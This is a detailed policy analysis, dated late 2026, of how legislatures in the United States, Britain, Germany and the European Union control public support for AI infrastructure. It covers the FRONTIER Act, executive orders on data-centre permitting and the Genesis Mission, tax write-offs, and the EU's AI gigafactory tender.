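Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people, despite a legal challenge from xAI that the Justice Department supported (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed. Its claim rests on free speech, so even a win would not settle whether federal law displaces state AI laws.

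In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, proposing a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that a year of such moves has produced no statute.

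The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The introduced version would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

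On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Deciding which laws count as more protective would probably lead to more litigation. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### Britain: votes on money, notice of risks

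British ministers need a statute to restrict people's rights, but they can sign contracts much as a private person can. Parliament constrains ministers mainly through its control of spending. Departments present their spending plans, called Estimates, to the House of Commons, which votes on them and then passes an Act to authorise the spending.

Voting on the Estimates, the government's requests for money, gives MPs only limited control over spending. They may propose to cut an Estimate but not to increase it, and the figures are so broad that a single compute contract may not appear separately. The Commons last rejected an Estimate in 1919, over a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. Under an understanding between the Treasury and MPs that dates from 1932, a lasting programme should also have its own statute, but this convention is not legally binding.

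Guarantees and other contingent liabilities follow a different procedure. Under the Treasury's manual, *Managing Public Money*, a department should notify Parliament before it takes on an unusual liability above £300,000 that no specific statute authorises. Ministers then normally wait 14 sitting days, which gives MPs a chance to object while the minister can still withdraw. The department is expected to deal with any objection before it goes ahead, but Parliament does not vote. Ministers can shorten the notice in urgent cases, and a court would be unlikely to cancel a guarantee because they had done so.

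### One deal in three countries

Suppose a government promises to give one AI company a disused airfield, guarantee a private loan of 5 billion (in euros, dollars or pounds), and buy compute worth 300 million a year for 15 years. The table leaves out planning permission, procurement rules and EU limits on state aid.

| Promise | Germany: is a vote needed? | United States: is a vote needed? | Britain: is a vote needed? |
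|---|---|---|---|
| Free land | Yes. The budget has to allow a transfer below full value. | Yes, unless a statute already allows the gift. Agencies can often lease land at market value without a new vote. | No. Ministers notify Parliament of a large gift. |
| Loan guarantee | Yes, but the yearly budget law sets general ceilings, and space under one is enough. | Yes. Congress has to authorise the guarantee and appropriate its expected cost. | Sometimes. Without a specific statute, ministers only give notice. |
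| Compute for 15 years | Yes. The budget has to authorise commitments for later years. | Yes. The general limit on multi-year contracts is five years, so a longer one usually needs its own statute. | Not on the contract. The Commons votes on the money year by year. |

The Bundestag would probably approve all three promises as part of a budget of several thousand pages. A member who objected only to this deal could try to amend the relevant lines in committee, but would have to accept or reject the whole budget in the final vote. The essential-matters doctrine would require little more, because German courts usually accept a budget entry as enough authority for a subsidy that does not restrict anyone's rights.

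Under the US Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress appropriates only the loss that executive branch officials expect from a loan guarantee. If they expect to lose 4% of a $5 billion loan, Congress votes on $200 million. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, the Treasury covers the difference without another vote. Officials have little history on which to base an estimate when the borrower is a young company whose income depends on how fast AI improves.

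An American agency could also avoid the five-year limit by signing a one-year contract with options to renew. That would protect Congress's control, but the company's lenders would find it much less reassuring than a 15-year promise.

In Britain, whether the Commons must vote on the guarantee depends on which statute ministers use. The Industrial Development Act 1982, for example, requires a Commons resolution when support for one project exceeds a set amount. A minister who relied on general powers instead would not need a vote. The compute contract is a harder problem for Parliament because, by the time MPs vote on the tenth year's payment, refusing it would mean breaking a contract the government signed a decade earlier.

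### Companies that need nothing from the treasury

If the company buys its own land, borrows from private lenders and sells compute to private customers, neither the three promises nor the votes in the table are necessary. The company still needs ordinary permits, but no constitutional rule in these countries requires it to ask a legislature whether the investment is a good idea.

Legislatures can pass laws that attach duties to private investment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess whether it was controlling catastrophic risks, but none would need permission to spend the money.

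The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a frontier model, including a company's internal use of it, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding of such a risk. Developers could challenge an order in court. Congress would receive a copy but would not vote on it, so it would make its main decision when it passed the Act and set the test for suspension.

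This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A president who bypassed it would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Without such a law, a president who wants to stop a private training run has to persuade the company or stretch an existing statute. The Defense Production Act is a poor fit because Congress wrote it mainly to get things made.

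## How much of America's AI infrastructure policy has Congress decided?

Since January 2025, Congress has decided how the federal government taxes investment in data centres and how much the Energy Department may spend on research. President Trump and his officials have decided most other AI infrastructure policy, usually under statutes that earlier Congresses passed for other purposes.

| Measure | Who decided | Money | What Congress did or learned |
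|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | Private companies | Up to $500bn, private | Nothing; the companies needed no approval |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House | None of its own | Could read the published plan |
| Permitting order, July 2025 | President | Financial support with no stated limit | The order requires no report to Congress |
| Leases of federal land | Energy, Interior and Defense departments | Rent or services from developers | Gets notice of larger military leases |
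| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | President | Over $5bn from agencies, $2.5bn from companies | Held a hearing 16 days later |
| Investment write-offs, July 2025 | Congress | About $363bn over ten years, all industries | Voted once, with no expiry date |
| Energy Department budget for 2027 | Congress | $1.2bn requested for an AI office | Both chambers rejected the request; no final budget yet |
| Defence policy bill for 2027 | Congress | Authorises spending but does not provide it | Still negotiating in early December 2026 |

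### Stargate and the Action Plan

On January 21, 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. The money was private, so Trump claimed no legal authority and Congress had nothing to approve. But he promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations", and he had declared a national energy emergency the day before.

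Some federal help for data centres never appears in the budget. The Energy Department has used the Federal Power Act, a law from the 1930s, to keep power plants running that were about to close. *AI First*, a critical report on federal support for the industry by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, counts six such coal, oil and gas plants. It estimates that doing the same for all 54 fossil-fuel plants due to retire could add $3 billion a year to customers' electricity bills, without Congress having to appropriate anything.

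The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with about 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Trump had ordered the plan in his first week in office, using his authority to direct his own officials. The plan provides no money and binds nobody outside the executive branch. Agencies need authority under an existing statute to carry out most of the recommendations.

### The permitting order

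Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A project qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital expenditure, or if it protects national security. Any of four cabinet secretaries can add other projects.

The order requires the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative to give these projects financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce. It sets no amount for this support. Agencies must identify existing programmes that could help. The whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the Commerce Department cannot award grants that Congress has not funded.

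The order's treatment of environmental review shows how a president can extend a decision Congress has made. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the effects of major federal actions. In 2023 Congress exempted loans and other financial aid if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses the money, but it did not say how much control is too little. The order presumes that an agency has too little control if its aid covers less than half of a project's total cost. A developer could therefore receive $4.9 billion towards a $10 billion data centre without the aid itself triggering a review, although a federal permit or lease still might. A court could reject the presumption, but only if somebody sued.

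Officials may list qualifying projects and their review schedules on a public website. Members of Congress can follow the permits there, like anyone else.

### Federal land

The permitting order also directs the Energy, Interior and Defense departments to make land available. President Biden began this policy six days before leaving office, with an order that required developers on federal sites to bring new clean power and pay the full cost of their projects. Trump revoked Biden's order after six months. Congress did not vote on the conditions or on their removal.

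The departments can lease land because of much older laws. The order cites one for the Energy Department that was amended in 1993, when the department was closing nuclear weapons plants and wanted to help the towns around them. The amendment lets the department lease surplus property at such sites for less than the market rent. Leases normally last up to ten years, but the Energy Secretary can offer a longer renewal if he or she finds that it would serve the public interest. In July 2025 the department chose four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. If it uses the 1993 power there, Congress will have authorised the leases, although its members voted for that power with towns that were losing weapons plants in mind.

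Congress has kept more control over military land. The law generally requires tenants to pay market value, in cash or services, and the armed forces must notify the defence committees before signing larger leases. The committees have time to object before a lease binds the government, but they cannot veto it.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an order that compares its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. It specifies no budget. The department must report its progress to the president every year, but the order doesn't mention reporting to Congress.

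Congress had already supported a smaller version of the Genesis Mission in the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and start building models with it. But the House Science Committee held its hearing on Genesis after the order was signed. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025) lists Darío Gil, the official in charge, as the only witness. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he was eager "to learn more about the Genesis Mission" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, 2025). Gil's superior, the Energy Secretary, first appeared before the committee in June 2026, 16 months after taking office.

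In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office to run Genesis and related work on quantum computing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the money would have come from unspent balances under a 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) instead describes it as a reallocation from the department's Office of Science, which funds much of America's basic research in physics. Either way, the request would have cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion.

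The House Appropriations Committee refused to fund the new office in its bill and raised the Office of Science's budget slightly, to $8.53 billion. The committee expressed support for Genesis but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three existing offices at about $467.8 million, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Neither figure is final. The department is working under a stopgap law that keeps spending at last year's level until midnight on December 11.

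Meanwhile the programme has grown. According to Wilkinson, about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, over four times what Congress refused to give the new office. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models, and such contributions need no appropriation.

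Agencies can legally spend research money on Genesis projects that fit the purpose Congress set for that money. It is disputed whether they are stretching that purpose. Gil has denied reports that the department is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). House appropriators were worried enough to direct the department to keep Genesis work in line with the original purpose of each programme that pays for it, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Such directions are not usually binding unless Congress puts them in the law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committee writes next year's budget.

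Through its control of the budget, Congress has therefore limited Genesis without deciding what the mission should be. Gil acknowledged this limit when he told Wilkinson that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

### The tax write-offs

The largest support Congress has approved comes through the tax code. A tax expenditure is revenue the government gives up by allowing a special deduction, credit or lower rate. It affects the deficit much as a grant would, but the company pays less tax instead of receiving a payment.

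Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of servers. It can deduct their cost from its taxable profits, and at the 21% federal corporate tax rate this saves it $21 million in total. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.2 million a year. If it can deduct everything at once, it saves the full $21 million in the first year. The Treasury collects $16.8 million less that year and $4.2 million more in each of the next four. The company has in effect received an interest-free loan, worth about $1.9 million if it would otherwise have paid 5% interest. (The usual schedule allows larger deductions in the early years, so the real gain is somewhat smaller.)

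If the company buys another $200 million of servers in the second year, the immediate write-off lets it deduct all $200 million that year. Under the five-year schedule it would have deducted $60 million, with $20 million for the first purchase and $40 million for the second. The Treasury therefore collects $29.4 million less than it would have under that schedule, instead of starting to recover the tax it deferred in the first year. The loan keeps growing as long as the company's spending does. The four biggest spenders on AI have been increasing their capital expenditure by more than three-quarters a year.

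Congress made the full first-year write-off permanent in the tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The write-off covers most equipment, including servers and much of the cooling and power equipment in a data centre, but a farmer buying a tractor can use it too. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that it would cost about $363 billion over ten years across all industries. The law passed the House 218 to 214 and the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking a tie.

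The write-off is permanent, so Congress does not have to vote on it again. Most appropriations expire, so either chamber can end a programme by refusing to renew it. To end the write-off, both chambers would have to pass a repeal, and the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The write-off also has no cap, and companies claim it when they file their taxes, so its cost to the Treasury depends on how much they decide to build. The government publishes estimates of its tax expenditures every year, but Congress does not have to vote on them.

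Yau and colleagues calculate that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together paid $49.7 billion less in federal income tax for 2025 than they would have at the full 21% rate. This figure covers every tax break the companies used, including those for research, stock options and foreign income, so it overstates the effect of the 2025 law. The companies will also pay some of this tax later. Still, the $49.7 billion is about 40 times the $1.2 billion that appropriators argued over for much of 2026.

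### What members of Congress have proposed

The annual defence policy bill passes almost every year, so members of Congress try to attach other measures to it. In 2025 the Senate's version would have made chip companies offer advanced accelerators to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators dropped this requirement from the final law. As of December 3, 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip export controls for this year's bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

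The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by giving Congress 30 days to block a proposed sale of advanced chips to China or another adversary, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The bill would not give Congress a say over what companies build in the United States.

Other members want to stop construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'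 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the ban would cover systems people already use. Neither proposal has become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

A less drastic option is to make public support conditional. Congress did this in 2022, when it barred chipmakers that accepted federal subsidies from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. The 2025 write-offs set no similar conditions for data centres. A 2026 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require large new data centres to bring their own power instead of drawing on the public grid. This would protect other customers from higher electricity bills, but it would apply whether or not a company received federal support.

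### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026, but the old Congress sits until January 3. It still has to settle the defence bill and either pass the Energy Department's budget or extend the stopgap. The proposals above and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless the old Congress passes them before January 3.

From January, Democrats will chair the House committees. They will be able to hold hearings on Genesis or on leases of federal land, subpoena documents the administration refuses to provide, and block new appropriations. Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget, had already called for a bill with more transparency about how agencies spend their money, according to FASEB.

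The House cannot revoke an executive order, and it cannot end the tax write-offs alone. Trump can veto a repeal of the write-offs until January 2029. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), some investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. A hostile House can make federal support less predictable, but most of these projects use private money and need permits from states and localities.

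### Is speed a good enough reason?

The administration argues that the United States is in a race for AI dominance and must avoid slow procedures. Many in the industry agree. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a report by a commission that included executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, calls for faster permitting and warns that time to act is running out. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for public investment in compute and energy to keep the American lead.

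Genesis offers some support for this view. The order gave the Energy Department 270 days to demonstrate a first version of its platform, and the department had hundreds of projects within a year. More than two months into the 2027 financial year, Congress still has not passed the department's budget. Judging by the Carnegie model, delay is expensive for private projects too. Executive discretion can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters elected the president and past Congresses chose to give his officials these powers.

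But the need for speed does not justify everything in the table. The Energy Secretary could send the annual Genesis report to Congress as well as to the president without delaying any research. A limit on the Commerce Department's financial support would not have delayed any permits. Congress also had no urgent reason to make the write-offs permanent, since it could have renewed them for a few years and then reviewed what they had cost.

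OpenAI also says in its paper that "democratic processes" should determine the pace of AI development. It proposes that a federal body evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Congress would write the rules under this plan, but would have to pass another law to stop a particular model.

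### Have the companies captured public planning?

Yau and colleagues call federal AI policy "a corporate takeover of state capacity". They report that major investors in AI companies helped to write executive orders and received senior White House jobs, and that nine large AI-related companies spent more than $95 million on lobbying in 2025. The Atlantic Council's commission is evidence that companies have access to legislators, but not that they dictate to them. Two senators and two representatives, including Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, were its honorary co-chairs, but the Council's staff and contributors wrote the report and controlled its conclusions.

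The charge applies most strongly to the permitting order. Any of four secretaries can add a project to the list, the financial support has no limit, and developers don't have to promise the public anything in return. The charge applies less to the write-offs. AI companies benefit enormously from them, but Congress passed a temporary version in 2017, years before the current boom, and businesses of every kind wanted it restored.

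Congress has also rejected some of what the industry and the administration wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the tax bill, despite lobbying by large technology companies. Appropriators later rejected the $1.2 billion for the AI office. A fully captured legislature would probably have approved both. But in both cases members were responding to someone else's proposal. They have not voted on how much AI infrastructure the country should have, or on what the companies owe the public for federal help with it.

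Congress can offer AI developers a statute, which would last longer than an executive order. Companies are signing contracts that last up to 20 years, while the next president can revoke Trump's orders as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. A developer might accept conditions on power and public reporting in exchange for stable rules on land or permits.

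## Who decides on the European Union's AI gigafactories?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law specifically for very large AI computing sites. Ministers from the member states made the final decision on it. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, could give an opinion but not block it. National parliaments have more power, because governments need their approval for about half of the public money.

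### From proposal to law

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed new powers for the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers. Its rules already covered "AI factories", public supercomputers with support staff for AI developers. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips. A gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many, and an industry-led consortium would build and run it.

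Most EU laws, including the AI Act, need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet. Joint undertakings are an exception. Under Articles 187 and 188(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council decides on a proposal from the Commission and only has to consult Parliament. A qualified majority of governments can accept the proposal as it stands, but they must be unanimous to change it against the Commission's wishes.

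The Council agreed on its position on December 9, 2025. Eight days later, Parliament voted 604 to 37 to approve the proposal with amendments. The final law entered into force in January 2026.

The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) was stricter in several places than the version ministers adopted, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). Parliament defined a gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, while the Council's definition has no number. Parliament wanted any extra EU money for gigafactories to depend on an economic impact assessment, a clear description of how it would be used and a timetable. The Council allowed it without these conditions, as long as somebody else matched it. Parliament also wanted the organisation leading each consortium to be free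 from conditions under foreign law, while the Council asked only that it have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control.

Parliament also wanted the money contributed by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to pay for compute only for Horizon projects. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* confirms that the law does not include this restriction. The Commission did support the Parliament amendments that ministers had already put in their own text, so Parliament had some influence on the wording.

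Parliament voted 604 to 37 in favour, so it would almost certainly have passed some version of this law even if it had held a veto. But with a veto, it could have insisted on its conditions for the money.

### What the right to be consulted protects

The EU's Court of Justice explained the purpose of consulting Parliament in *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980), a case about production quotas for isoglucose, a starch-based sweetener that competed with sugar. In March 1979 the Council asked Parliament for an opinion on the quotas, which were due to start on July 1. In May, at its last session before the first direct European elections, Parliament voted down its committee's draft opinion and sent the matter back to the committee. The Council adopted the quotas on June 25 without waiting for Parliament's opinion. Roquette Frères, a French producer, sued, and Parliament joined the case on the company's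 side.

The court annulled the quotas. It held that consultation lets Parliament play "an actual part in the legislative process", and that this reflects the basic democratic principle that the people share in power through a representative assembly. Besides asking for Parliament's opinion, the Council had to receive it or at least try every means of getting it, but it had not even requested an extra session of Parliament.

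The ruling helped the producers only briefly. In 1981 the Council consulted Parliament properly and reimposed the quotas retroactively for the same period. The court upheld the quotas the following year.

Under later rulings, the Council must consult Parliament again if the final text differs in essence from the one Parliament considered, unless Parliament wanted the changes. Ministers may agree on a provisional position before Parliament gives its opinion, as they did on December 9, provided they do not adopt the law. If Parliament holds back its opinion without good reason, it cannot complain when the Council adopts the law without it.

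Parliament's main leverage is therefore delay. But governments that wanted to spend EU pandemic recovery money on gigafactories had to transfer it to EuroHPC JU by August 31, 2026. The Council said it was bringing the law into force the day after publication so that such funds could be mobilised in time. If Parliament had taken a few more months over its opinion, it might have won the Horizon restriction, but it might also have cost some countries the money for sites that most MEPs supported.

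### Who votes under Article 12b

The new law's main provision on gigafactories, Article 12b, leaves most public decisions to EuroHPC JU's governing board. The board approves each call for bids, selects the winners and sets the rules for using the EU's access time (its share of a site's computing capacity). The Commission casts half the votes on behalf of the EU, the participating member states cast the other half, and Parliament has no seat. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of those states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The Commission can therefore block any decision, and so can a group of states with more than 35% of the population.

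Each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that help to pay for the site. The consortium needs this body's prior approval for:

- access agreements with organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about Europe's security or strategic interests;
- major changes to the site's ownership, control or finances, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
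- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

When the governing board makes decisions about a gigafactory, each country's votes depend on how much it has committed to that site, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. If a single country pays the whole national share, both it and the Commission have to agree.

These powers would let public officials stop a sale to a foreign buyer. Officials could not normally stop a European customer from training a particular model, because the consortium keeps its "management and operational autonomy". (The AI Act applies to the model separately.) The law doesn't specify who judges whether a foreign customer "might raise concerns". The tender rules require the operator to screen customers first, so the public body may depend on the operator to report doubtful ones.

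The board has more control over the EU's own access time. It must provide this time free of charge to public bodies, to companies doing certain EU-funded research, and to smaller companies for their own innovation. If one type of user gets far too much time compared with demand, the board must correct this. It can also hold a competition for free access to develop open frontier models, which the winners would have to make widely available.

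By January 31 each year, the site's operator must send the board an audit report and data on how the EU's access time was used. Article 12b does not require anyone to send these to Parliament. But Parliament votes each year on whether to approve how EuroHPC JU spent its budget, after the EU's Court of Auditors checks the accounts. A refusal would embarrass the managers but would not cancel any contracts.

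### What the public gets for its money

The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital expenditure on a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must at least match it. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the building and the running costs. Each side gets access time in proportion to what it has paid.

Suppose the equipment costs €4 billion. The EU can pay up to €680 million, and the host country must pay at least as much as the EU. If each pays €680 million, they cover 34% of the cost together, and each gets 17% of the access time for at least five years. The consortium pays the other €2.64 billion and can sell 66% of the capacity.

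If this site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the public share would equal 34,000 of them. At full theoretical speed, that share would take about six months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, while New Carlisle would take about a week. Public users could finish sooner if they temporarily used the whole site, but under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the operator only has to make its best efforts to free up capacity for a job that large.

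The public share will often be below 34% because the tender also limits the EU's contribution in euros. A medium-sized site can receive at most €500 million from the EU over its two phases. If its equipment cost €4 billion, the EU's share would be 12.5%, and an equal national contribution would bring the public share to 25%.

The law lets the EU either pay for part of the equipment and own that part, or promise to buy access time of equivalent value. The tender uses the second method. Public authorities will make regular payments for five years for a package that includes computing, software and ready-made AI models. Bidders quote the hourly prices, and the number of hours the authorities get will depend on those prices. The authorities will own no machines, but they won't start paying until the site has passed a technical audit and opened, so the consortium bears most of the risk that it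 never gets built.

### The 2026 tender

On July 30, 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion in public money and an expected €20 billion or more in private investment. Eighteen member states had signed an agreement to buy access time jointly. The amounts below are per site, and the host country or a group of countries must contribute at least as much.

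| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money available now | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if future budgets provide it | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
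| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

Eight more countries have agreed to contribute to the medium sites. At their minimum full size, the seven gigafactories together would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, fewer than New Carlisle already had in October 2026. Consortia can build more, but they won't receive more EU money for it.

Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is available under its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. With matching national money, about a fifth of the advertised €10 billion is nearly secured. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, a successor to EuroHPC JU and then the EU's yearly budgets.

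Parliament has much more power here than it had in 2025. The Council cannot adopt the long-term budget without Parliament's consent, and the two institutions decide the yearly budgets together. Parliament could ask again for its rejected conditions in return for agreeing to the second phase. It has to accept or reject the long-term budget as a whole, and it is unlikely to turn down seven years of EU spending over gigafactories. But it can propose changes to individual lines in the yearly budgets.

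The contracts make this control easier to use. They commit the EU only to the first phase, so refusing the remaining €4 billion would not break a promise. A British minister who signed a 15-year compute contract would leave later parliaments less free to refuse the spending. But bidders for the gigafactories must submit a binding plan to reach full size without knowing whether most of the public money will arrive, which may deter some of them.

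### Why the deadlines moved

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on October 22 that the Commission had moved the bidding deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids. The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days. Still, the 76 expressions of interest in 2025 had taken very little to submit, while a real bid needs financing for a project expected to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to the tender documents.

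EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) changed again on November 5, moving the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027 so that member states can "complete their national budgetary procedures" and submit their commitments. The deadline for large sites stayed at December 3. Two days after it passed, EuroHPC JU had apparently not announced how many bids it had received.

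EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but that now looks difficult for the medium sites. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing a contract to open its first phase, so even the large sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

### What national parliaments approve

Under Article 12b, a country has to commit its share before the call for bids opens, which is awkward for a government whose parliament has not yet voted on the money. In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU let such a government make a provisional commitment and confirm it six weeks before the deadline for bids. If the same rule applies to the medium sites, their governments have until December 24 to confirm.

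EAIF (2026), a European AI association, warned in March that the tight timetable was a problem for countries that had already adopted their 2026 budgets. By November, national budget procedures had delayed up to four of the seven sites by two months. National parliaments can therefore affect an EU programme through their control of national budgets, even when they have no vote on the EU law.

In Germany, the federal government raised its planned support by about €200 million, to €1 billion, in August, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). Germany would need exactly this amount to match the maximum EU contribution to one large site. The Bundestag has to authorise such multi-year payments in the budget.

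The research ministry announced the increase. In November the Bundestag's budget committee approved a 2027 budget of €21.97 billion for the ministry, a net €301,000 more than the government had proposed (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). The committee also approved a separate infrastructure fund, which might cover some of the cost. Hausding (2026), in *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*, dates the final vote on the whole budget to November 27, after a 90-minute debate.

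Members had to vote without knowing which consortium would receive any gigafactory money. EuroHPC JU told governments that they would have no role in evaluating the bids, although they vote when the governing board approves the result. One reason is the EU's limits on state aid, which is national support that favours particular companies. Support counts as state aid only if the state is responsible for the decision to give it, so a government that sets its own conditions on who can win may bring its payment under those limits. EuroHPC JU warned that even restricting support to single-country projects could have this effect. A parliament can refuse or cap the money, but it can do little to demand a different kind of consortium. A country does not have to pay if no site there wins.

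National parliaments have more freedom over how the access time is used afterwards, because each country allocates its own share. In the €4 billion example, that share would be 17% of the site. France has committed €100 million and says the capacity will serve its public administrations, including research and hospitals. Its parliament could write those priorities into law, or require ministers to publish who gets the time.

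### Are the gigafactories worth it?

The Commission argues that Europe can't develop the next generation of frontier models on its existing AI factories, which are suited mainly to mid-range models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the computing power of gigafactories "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) presents the public sector as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders reduce the risk for other investors. On the official figures, each public euro would bring in about two private euros. Nobody can know how much of that private money would have gone into European data centres anyway.

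Open Future, a civil-society group that works on digital policy, doubts that the plan will make Europe more independent. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), it points out that a consortium can show it is commercially viable by signing up hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) as customers. These companies could run their part of the site themselves, and their services would be exempt from some of the rules meant to keep data and operations under European control. Public money could then help build more capacity for the companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

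The tender contains some protection against this. The organisation leading the consortium must be under European control, and the operator has to screen the end users of the whole site, including the hyperscalers' customers. Bidders also need a plan with dates for finding more European customers, but this is weaker than reserving capacity for European users, as EAIF had asked. EAIF had also asked for prior approval of every allocation to non-European users, but the law requires approval only for agreements that might raise concerns.

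Outsiders may also find it hard to check who benefits. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) questions whether anyone can effectively trace the money in the EU's AI strategy. The yearly data on access time would help if the governing board published it, ideally with the names of the larger users.

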